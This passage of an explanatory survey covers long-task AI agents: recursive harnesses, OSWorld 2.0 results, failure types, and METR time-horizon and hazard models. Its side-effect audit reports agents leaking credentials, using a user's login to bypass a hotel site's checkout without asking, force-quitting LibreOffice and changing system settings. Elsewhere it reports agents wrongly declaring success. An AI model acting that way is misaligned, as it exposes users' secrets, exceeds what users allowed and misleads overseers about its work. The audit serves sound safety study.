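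Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, found a similar pattern with a full-sized language model. They trained Recursive Language Models on short tasks and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With recursion, a longer task mostly meant that the model made more calls, each similar in size to those it had seen in training. Scores on the long versions closely followed scores on the short ones. This was not true of the same model without a harness.

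RLM-27B, a model trained to write better splitting programs, averaged 58.5 on eight harder benchmarks, compared with 46.1 for the untrained model in the same harness. It also needed 6.5 turns per task instead of 18.4. The training tasks were artificial, but Claude Opus 5.5 had designed them after seeing other examples from the same benchmarks, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform on entirely new kinds of work.

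A final test chained four tasks, and the model had to solve each one to receive the next. RLM-27B solved 97.5% of these tasks individually, so it should have completed about 90% of the chains if chaining made the tasks no harder. It completed 55.2% of the chains, working through all four tasks in one context. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh call lowered this to 47.2%, but training it on examples of this raised it to 77.5%. The same training lowered the original model's completion rate from 19.3% to 9.9%, probably because that model could not yet solve the individual tasks reliably.

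### Summaries, notes and trimming

A harness can also keep a long task within the context without recursive calls. Each method loses different information.

| Method | What the model can still read in the invoice task | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | The last few invoices | Anything older, whether or not it matters |
| Summary | The sum so far and a short account of the work | Details that seemed unimportant when it wrote the summary |
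| Written notes | Any fact it saved, if it opens the notes again | Facts it never wrote down |
| Recursive calls | The table that each batch returned | How each call reached its result |
| Input held in a variable | Any invoice, if its code looks there | Invoices that its search terms miss |

A summary is enough when later steps need only a small running record, such as a total and the name of the last file. It works badly when any early detail might matter later. To find duplicate invoices, for example, the agent has to compare each one with all the others. OOLONG-Pairs requires the same kind of comparison, and the summarising agent scored 0.1 on it.

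These methods can also be combined. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that write computer-checked mathematics. Each sub-agent starts with a fresh context, but the main agent can give it notes, such as a list of statements known to be false. One agent can search for useful results and leave a memo so the next doesn't have to repeat the search.

### What a returned answer leaves out

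A short result saves space, but the main agent can't see what the sub-agent left out. For example, "total: 48,210.55" doesn't show that three of the invoices were in dollars. The main agent could preserve that information by asking for a row per file, with the currency and any doubts. The sub-agent can also lose sight of the larger goal. In their logic-puzzle experiment, Yang, Srebro and Li gave every call the original problem and kept each subtask's description next to its answer.

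A wrong split is harder to detect, because every part can be correct by itself. Suppose a supplier issued an invoice and later cancelled it with a credit note. If the two files are in different batches, each call can report its file accurately, but the main agent may still count the cancelled invoice as owed, an error that only a check on the combined result would find.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested how much instructions for splitting a task affect scores on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of linked steps. The instructions told the root model to list the subproblems and their dependencies, copy each question word for word, and verify each answer before using it. If an answer failed, only that subproblem ran again. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% as a Recursive Language Model, and 65.6% as a Recursive Language Model with the instructions. On the maths problems, its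 score fell from 26.0% alone to 5.6% with recursion, then rose to 32.0% when the instructions were added.

One continuous context is usually better when the material fits and each step depends on details of the previous ones. Editing a contract is an example, since a change to one definition can affect every clause. If the agent still needs to delegate, it can use a sub-agent that already has relevant context. Claude Code can create a "fork", a sub-agent that inherits the whole context. Under the rules of *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, the main agent should resume an existing sub-agent if it already has the relevant information.

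### Sub-agents that operate a computer

Most of these measurements come from text, code and puzzles, but agents on real computers use the same design. *CORPGEN* (2026) describes a simulated office worker that passes screen work in Windows to a separate computer-using agent and receives a structured result, so the clicks and screenshots stay out of the main agent's context.

The quality of the helper seems to matter, since StateAct did much worse when a smaller model replaced its screenshot specialist. StateAct's gains don't show whether delegation itself helped, because its main agent could also read files directly.

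Splitting a computer task is riskier than splitting a reading task because sub-agents can change the same machine. Two of them could overwrite each other's work in a spreadsheet, and a retry after a partial failure could send an email twice. In the invoice task, the ten calls should therefore only read files and return rows, and the main agent should write the spreadsheet after the rows pass the checks.

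## Recognising where reasoning fails on long computer tasks

An agent that does several tasks well one at a time can still fail when a user asks for them together. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) measured this with CompWoB, a set of 50 tasks made from the small MiniWoB pages on which RCI had done well. Each joins two to eight of the original tasks into one instruction with "and then". For example, the agent has to tick some boxes, enter a password and close a dialog.

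The researchers tested RCI and two other prompting methods, using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The agents had information about the original tasks but no examples of the combinations. Their average success rate was 94.0% on single tasks and 24.9% on combined ones. An agent with an independent 94% chance of completing each part would still complete 61% of eight-part tasks, so combining the parts probably made them harder. The success rate of smaller models trained on recordings of the single tasks fell less, from 85.4% to 54.8%. The best trained model, HTML-T5++, scored 95.2% and 61.5%.

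Furuta and colleagues also changed the order of the instructions, as in "solve task B, and solve task C, after solving task A". Performance dropped by another 6.9% for the prompted agents, which were already scoring lower, and by 23.8% for the trained ones.

Some of the limits behind these results no longer apply. RCI wrote its plan before it had seen the later pages, whereas current agents look at the screen as they work. The models of 2023 could also read only short pages. CompWoB tasks took about seven steps on average, and GPT-6 Astra does well on OSWorld tasks that take more.

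Combining tasks still causes failures. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four, and the best of four agents completed 31% of the chains. When the agents received all the tasks in one prompt, they failed mostly by producing inexact files. Three of the four did better when given the tasks one at a time, but then they more often made fragmented progress or disengaged from the later tasks.

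### What OSWorld 2.0 requires

In most office work, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. *OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in June 2026, has 108 workflows of this kind, including visa applications, purchase orders and video editing. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as a task in the original OSWorld. Trained annotators designed about 90% of the tasks. Two people then completed each task to check that it was possible.

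The researchers built 31 websites that stand in for services such as Gmail and Slack, so every attempt starts with the same emails and records. In ten of the tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it has to do. Six other tasks contain a gap or an error that only the user can resolve. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, and the scoring program checks them against the final state of the machine. The partial score counts the checkpoints met, while binary completion requires all of them, so the two can differ widely. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints would complete only 25% of its tasks.

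The table shows results for runs of up to 500 steps, with each model's reasoning either switched on or at its highest setting. The first three models could send several actions at once.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
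| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |

The best system completed about 22 of the 108 tasks. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. It completed about as many tasks with 500 steps as with 150.

Longer tasks had lower completion rates. On the 25 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 completed 24% and Opus 4.7 completed 20%. On tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, both completed about 5%. None of the four models in this comparison, which leaves out Opus 4.8, completed any of the 17 tasks longer than 163 minutes. That is a small sample, and an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 17 about one time in six.

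Short tasks can also be hard for agents. Of the tasks that a person could finish in under 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for the agents (an average partial score above 70%), while 44% were hard (an average below 30%). Many of the hard tasks required quick reactions or a careful look at an image or video.

### A reimbursement claim in 493 steps

In one workflow, the user has attended the NeurIPS conference and given a talk at Stanford, and asks the agent to claim the costs. The receipts are in the user's email, the charges are in a bank account, and a guideline document explains the rules. The user adds that an earlier expense report contains their personal details. The main steps of one attempt were these:

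| Step | Where | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Guideline | Read the account code for each type of expense |
| 10–102 | Email | Found receipts for the conference, flights and two Airbnb stays |
| 139 | Earlier expense report | Looked up the employee number and cost centre |
| 249 | Bank account | Compared four travel charges with the receipts |
| 274 | Terminal | Ran a script that put screenshots of the evidence into three attachments |
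| 290 | New expense report | Filled in the general information |
| 492 | New expense report | Submitted the claim with five expense lines |

Each step is fairly simple. On one Airbnb receipt, the agent had to choose the total of $2,353.99 rather than the separate figures for the nights, service fee and taxes. The hard part is using all these details correctly hundreds of steps later.

The attempt earned a partial score of 0.76 but counts as a failure under binary scoring. Although the claim the agent submitted looked finished, the location for the daily allowance contained errors and a few images were missing from the attachments.

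The researchers use this task as an example of both forgetting details and failing to verify the result. The submitted form can't show whether the agent lost the allowance rule from its context or still had the rule and never compared the form with it. In either case, the agent could have caught the error by reopening the guideline before submitting.

### How each failure appears in a trajectory

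**Dropped constraints** are requirements that the agent reads, and may even repeat in its reasoning, but doesn't meet in the result. File formats and naming rules are common examples. In one task, GPT-5.5 watched a tutorial on a slide effect called Morph and identified the right features, but it delivered rendered images when the task required editable objects.

**Missed updates.** A new message appears on the screen, but the agent doesn't open it or doesn't revise its earlier work. In a purchase-order task, the manager posts rules in a team chat and later makes an exception for one camera. Another message raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that read the chat only once, before these changes, would fill in the form correctly under the old rules.

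**Hidden state** is information that is on the computer but isn't in the request or in an obvious place. An agent that misses it leaves a field blank or makes up a value instead of opening the file or page that has the answer. In the reimbursement task, the agent avoided this by looking up the employee number in the old report.

**Conflicting sources.** The final value comes from a real document, but the wrong one, as with the invoice of 2 June in the earlier example. This is easy to miss in a quick check because the value does have a source.

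**Guessing instead of asking.** The trajectory shows the agent reaching a problem it can't resolve alone and continuing without asking the user. One task is to apply for a student visa document that requires proof of $18,000, but the bank certificate on file shows $12,000. Weaker agents submitted it anyway. Opus 4.7 stopped at step 283 and asked for a new certificate. It then noticed that the replacement was in a hidden folder and had the same account number and dates as the first one, and asked the user about that too.

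An agent has **skipped verification** if its last actions before finishing don't include reopening the result or comparing it with the request. The researchers labelled each attempt and found that GPT-5.5 stopped too early or wrongly declared success in 83% of its attempts, and Opus 4.7 in 80%. GPT-5.5 ran short of steps or time in only one of 108 attempts, which partly explains why a larger step limit didn't help it.

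**Stale clicks.** The agent chooses the right target, but the target moves before the click. On a hotel booking site, a pop-up drifts around the screen while the model chooses an action, so its click lands where the close button used to be. The sign is a series of reasonable clicks that have no effect. The researchers argue that an agent working from separate screenshots can't reliably solve this, but Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up in one attempt, and GPT-5.5 avoided it by calling the site's internal functions. An agent may therefore find a way around the delay, though not always one the user would want.

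### Repair and two styles of working

Agents spent little effort fixing their mistakes, with recovery and repair together taking up less than 7% of activity for every model analysed. Across the models, verification took up 9.8% of activity and working out what was on the screen took up 15.5%. GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviours from reports on the attempts, and people then checked the labels.

The researchers expect that more monitoring and repair would greatly improve results. Their figures don't test this, since an agent can't repair a mistake it hasn't noticed. Even StateAct's separate final check passed most imperfect results.

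GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed in different ways. The figures come from one run of each model, so they don't show that either model's way of working caused its results.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on code, files and program interfaces | 78% | 37% |
| Attempts with problems reading or using the screen | 20% | 46% |
| Attempts with repeated, unproductive retries | 56% | 91% |
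| Partial score on tasks that require visual precision | 51.2% | 43.9% |
| Partial score on the six tasks that require asking the user | 43.1% | 52.0% |

In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed one approval. GPT-5.5 tended to take a shortcut that broke something in the application's own format, while Opus 4.7 tended to keep working through the interface without reaching an exact result.

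Scoring errors may account for some of the lost credit. For about 40% of each model's attempts, the labels include a possible mismatch between the state the agent left and the state the scoring program recorded. In the visa task, Opus 4.7 handled the certificate correctly and lost its remaining points because of a scoring fault.

### The audit of side effects

An agent can also meet every checkpoint and still cause harm that the score doesn't include. For some tasks, the researchers added checks for eight kinds of side effect, including leaked passwords, damaged documents and changes to security settings.

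In one such task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code to GitLab. At step 36 it displayed a file of credentials and called them "not relevant". At step 56 it saw a secret key written into one of the programs, and it later uploaded that program with the key still in it. The attempt scored the full 1.0 but failed the credential check. In another task, an agent saw that the disk had about 398 MB of free space and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

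The researchers also looked for risky methods in all 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The agents read hidden application data in about 14% of the attempts and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. Opus 4.7 bypassed it in 45 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 27, mainly because Opus 4.7 changed system settings more. In the hotel task, GPT-5.5 searched the website's code for internal functions, used one to open the checkout page under the user's login, and scored 1.0. In another attempt, an agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

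These percentages don't measure actual harm. StateAct reads application data directly by design, and a user who has approved that method may prefer it to hundreds of clicks. The hotel case is more worrying because the agent used a login to get around the site's normal steps without asking.

### Newer scores and what they measure

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly since June 2026, but published figures often mix partial scores with binary completion rates. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) reported a 73% "success rate" for Simular's agent Sai and concluded that agents could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help. The 73% is a partial score. According to Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, Sai fully completed only 28.25% of the tasks. The 62.6% that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol is also a partial score.

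The table combines results from Steel.dev with scores from an Anthropic table that Vellum reproduced. Snorkel AI, which ran two of the tests, is a partner in the benchmark.

| System | Partial score | Binary completion | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's developers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
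| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google, on a subset |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, on a subset |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic |

The highest listed binary completion is 41.7%, about twice the best result in June. Part of that increase may come from Anthropic's changes to the tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run. Opus 5's binary completion was 31.4% in Snorkel's test and 39.6% in Anthropic's table, which shows how much the conditions can matter. Snorkel's result suggests a smaller improvement since June, from about 21% to 31%.

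The choice of metric can also change the ranking. In Snorkel's test, Sai has a higher partial score than Opus 5 but a lower binary completion rate. Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score, whereas Epoch AI charts binary completion.

Most of the newer results come from the companies that make the systems. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the official list had not changed since 25 June. Steel.dev has no results for the newest flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

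### What the failures show about reasoning

OSWorld 2.0 argues that agents can click and write code well enough but can't keep track of a whole task, which would make the problem mostly one of memory and attention. It identifies four main weaknesses: finding hidden information, tracking many items, resolving conflicts and responding to changes.

Their scores only partly support this. Opus 4.7's average partial score was about 49% over all tasks. It scored 50.4% on tasks with hidden information and 52.5% on those with many items, but 44.0% on media editing and 43.2% on following tutorials. GPT-5.5 scored 51.4% on tasks with conflicting sources and 37.5% on following tutorials. A task can belong to several categories, and an agent can fail it for a reason unrelated to any of them, so the researchers rely more on a separate analysis of individual attempts. Still, the raw scores don't show that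 memory is a bigger problem than perception.

**Perception** errors clearly cause some failures. In the office tests by Artificial Analysis, the best agents lost points mostly by misreading the screen. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent had to cover every spider in a video game clip with black pixels. It chose a suitable tool and preserved the video's length, but at one point it covered the right side of the picture when the spider was on the left.

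StateAct tests more directly whether agents fail because they misread the screen, since its main agent doesn't depend on pixels. With the same model, binary completion rose only modestly and most tasks remained incomplete, so misreading the screen is unlikely to be the main cause of failure on these workflows.

Clicking errors are even less likely to be the main cause of failure in the best models. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided each of 305 tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals, each dependent on earlier ones. A model then judged whether each step made progress. Its judgments of whether a subgoal was complete matched those of human annotators 94% of the time. Between 83% and 93% of clicks by the eight proprietary models made progress, compared with 39% of clicks by MiniMax M3, which often missed the button.

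The evidence for weak memory comes mainly from reading agents' trajectories. ChainWorld adds some support, since three of four agents did better when they didn't have to handle all the instructions at once. A stronger test would give the same agent a reliable list of requirements and findings throughout each task and measure how many more tasks it completed. OSWorld 2.0 doesn't include that experiment. Agents also had difficulty with many short tasks, which suggests that memory is only part of the problem.

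**Reasoning** is a better explanation when the agent has the right information and draws the wrong conclusion. Sonnet 4.6 recognised what the credentials were but didn't work out that uploading them would be a problem. Agents can also fail to recognise that a subgoal is impossible. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each impossible subgoal it attempted, and Sonnet 5 spent 39.8.

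More reasoning doesn't always help a model judge which subgoals are impossible. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge other agents' attempts, it labelled 9.7% of subgoals impossible with reasoning switched off and 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting. Human annotators labelled 15.3% impossible.

**Missing training** can be the underlying cause of any of these problems. The share of Claude's dragging and pointer movements that made progress rose from 41% in Opus 4.7 to 74% in Opus 4.8, and Wang and colleagues suggest this reflects deliberate training. They also tested agents on less common versions of Linux and unfamiliar desktops. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, an open model, completed 66.7% of tasks with unusual applications but only 32.9% of those on the unfamiliar systems. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 76.1% and 78.5%, respectively. The two sets contain different tasks, but the pattern fits a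 lack of varied training in the open model.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argued in July that larger models and more tokens were a dead end, because agents spend enormous computation on avoiding the interface. GPT-5.5's behaviour supports the point about avoidance. The prediction of a dead end has held up less well, since newer models have raised binary completion by about half, according to Snorkel's figures. Those gains could come from better training as much as from size, so they don't show that size alone is enough.

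For a single failure, the trajectory can usually narrow down the cause. In the reimbursement task, someone could check the allowance location in this order:

1. Find out whether the agent ever opened the rule and the evidence for the trip. If it didn't, the failure was in searching or asking.
2. Compare what the agent wrote down with what was on the screen. A mismatch points to perception.
3. Check whether the correct information was still in the context when the agent filled in the form. If the harness had removed it, the cause was memory.
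4. If the information was still there, give the model only the rule and the travel details and ask for the location. A correct answer suggests that it lost track of the information among everything else in the context. A wrong answer points to its reasoning or its knowledge of expense rules.

The last test needs several runs, since the answers can vary.

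## Estimating how success falls with task length

The reimbursement attempt took 493 steps and failed under binary scoring because of a few errors. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make such an error, and a simple formula gives a first estimate of how much this lowers the chance of success.

### The step-accuracy formula

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. Errors on different steps are independent, and the agent never repairs one. It completes the task only if every step is right, so

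success rate = p^n.

To find the length at which the success rate falls to some value s, set p^n = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln p = ln s, or

n = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | under 0.01% | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
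| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 steps | 105 steps |

When p is close to 1, the half-success length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Improving p from 98% to 99% extends the half-success length from 34 steps to 69, though it adds only one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues from this formula that progress can seem to slow on benchmarks of short tasks while the length of task a model can finish is still growing fast.

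Repairing errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. If the agent notices and fixes half of its errors, an error rate of 1% per step becomes 0.5%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 138.

### Carrying out a plan the model already has

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether step accuracy stays constant. To measure execution, meaning carrying out the steps of a plan, separately from planning, they put a dictionary in the prompt that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan anything or know anything that wasn't in the prompt.

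Five of the seven models in the main test got the first addition right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones.

Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were just as susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest it comes from training a model to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue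 with more of them.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on had the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning rewards the right answer rather than the most likely text, or because the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn from scratch. Removing old turns from the context helped models without reasoning too, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

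Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But numbers can be added in any order, so this test is easier than a computer task in which each step depends on the one before.

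In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models only appear to think, because they eventually fail as a task gets longer. Sinha and colleagues replied that those models followed the correct plan for many steps before failing, so they probably knew the plan and slipped while carrying it out. Their own experiment shows that execution errors alone can produce this kind of collapse, but it used a different task, so it doesn't prove that such errors explain every failure in the original study. The remedy depends on the cause. An agent that knows the procedure but slips on repetition 80 can write a script to do the repeating, but a script won't help if the procedure is wrong.

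### METR's time horizon

Few office tasks divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure length by how long a task takes a person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has skilled people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, most of them in software. It then fits a curve to the agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here, t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

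In METR's first paper on the method, from 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The horizon is the amount of human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate, as METR (2026) explained in a note in January. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unsupervised for 27 hours, and agents usually work much faster than people. The estimates are imprecise. The same note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

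The trend is more certain than any single model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The choice of tasks affects both measures. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

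Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending an agent's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

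Horizons also apply best to work that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

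*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data on work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolates from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the tasks and methods differ, but they are a good reason not to apply a benchmark horizon directly to everyday work.

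### Does an agent have a half-life?

A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work, so users need to know how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed 90% or 99% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer based on survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until something fails. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord assumed that it is the same for every minute of human time in a task. The success rate then halves with each extra horizon's worth of work, as radioactivity does with each half-life:

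success rate = 0.5^(t/h).

This is the step formula again, with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate s:

t_s = h × (ln s / ln 0.5).

Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The people in METR's study did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

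Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change during a task. It has one more parameter, the shape κ:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^κ).

A shape parameter of 1 gives the constant hazard that Ord proposed. The hazard falls as the task goes on if the shape is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found shapes below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and a shape of about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis.

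The revised curve predicts better results on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and worse results on shorter ones. The horizon at success rate s becomes

t_s = h × (ln s / ln 0.5)^(1/κ).

The table applies this to a 27-hour horizon.

| Success rate | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.75 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6.0 hours | 4.1 hours |
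| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

Every row below the first is an extrapolation. At a 99% success rate, ln s / ln 0.5 is 0.0145. Multiplying 27 hours by this ratio gives 23 minutes, while first raising the ratio to the power 1/0.75 gives about 6 minutes. Nobody has shown which curve shape, if any, fits the agents with the longest horizons.

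The data don't yet show which curve is better. METR's curve fits about as well as the Weibull, and each fits better for seven models, but the two differ greatly at high success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of METR's, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

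### Falling hazard or a mixture of tasks?

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as Hamilton's result, which seems to show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. For example, the hazard could be constant within each task, with half of all tasks being hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half being easy, with a half-life of 16 hours.

| Human time | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average | One constant hazard, matched at 1 hour |
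|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 8% |

The average success rate falls more slowly with task length than it would under a constant hazard, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind of task. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the agent improves as it works. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

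Zhao (November 2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, under a standard model in which tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is 0.6 or higher. The hazard within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, and the fitted shape was 0.53.

Repeating each task provides some of the missing information. If the hazard within tasks is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed (Pass^k with k = 2) equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. The length that gives the same chance is less than double if the hazard rises during a task and more than double if it falls.

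Even this method assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains of 24 steps eight times each, as well as 48-step chains that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued. Three more experiments, including one on a second model, found the same effect.

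Most of the drop in performance on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and little of it came from having to produce more answers. The tasks were artificial and the models small, but a success rate measured on short tasks may overestimate success even on the first steps of a long one.

### What 10,664 trajectories show

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) measured the decline directly by giving nine models tasks of increasing length. Three of the four kinds of task required following a stream of instructions, such as updating account balances or editing a short string. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each node with a tool to find the next. The table gives success rates for five of the models on that task.

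| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Mittal concludes that success follows the p^n formula, which fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The results in this table fall faster than that. From Qwen2.5-72B's 87% success rate over 8 links, the formula predicts 76% over 16, but the actual rate was 13%. A test that stopped at 4 links would not have revealed this drop. The models are old by late 2026, so we can infer little about current agents from the lengths at which these failed, but any agent could have a sudden drop just beyond the tested range.

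The study also attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context. When Mittal shortened the history that the model could read, success fell faster as tasks got longer. This is evidence against careless trimming, but the shortened history also lacked some of the model's earlier work, so the test doesn't show that a long context is harmless. In Zhao's experiment, a longer input did lower accuracy.

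The paper's projections for real benchmarks are not usable. They start from an average step accuracy of 0.61 and give a success rate of 42% over 8 steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

### Why human time is a poor guide to screen work

The time a person needs for a task best predicts an agent's success when the same things make the task slow for the person and hard for the agent. In software work, longer tasks often require both to understand more code and try more fixes. On graphical tasks, the time a person needs can be a poor measure of how hard the task is for an agent.

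Some visual tasks, such as closing the drifting pop-up on the hotel site, take people almost no effort but are hard for agents. This is one reason agents did badly on many of the short tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Ord makes the same point about simple spatial reasoning, which people do quickly but AI systems can get wrong.

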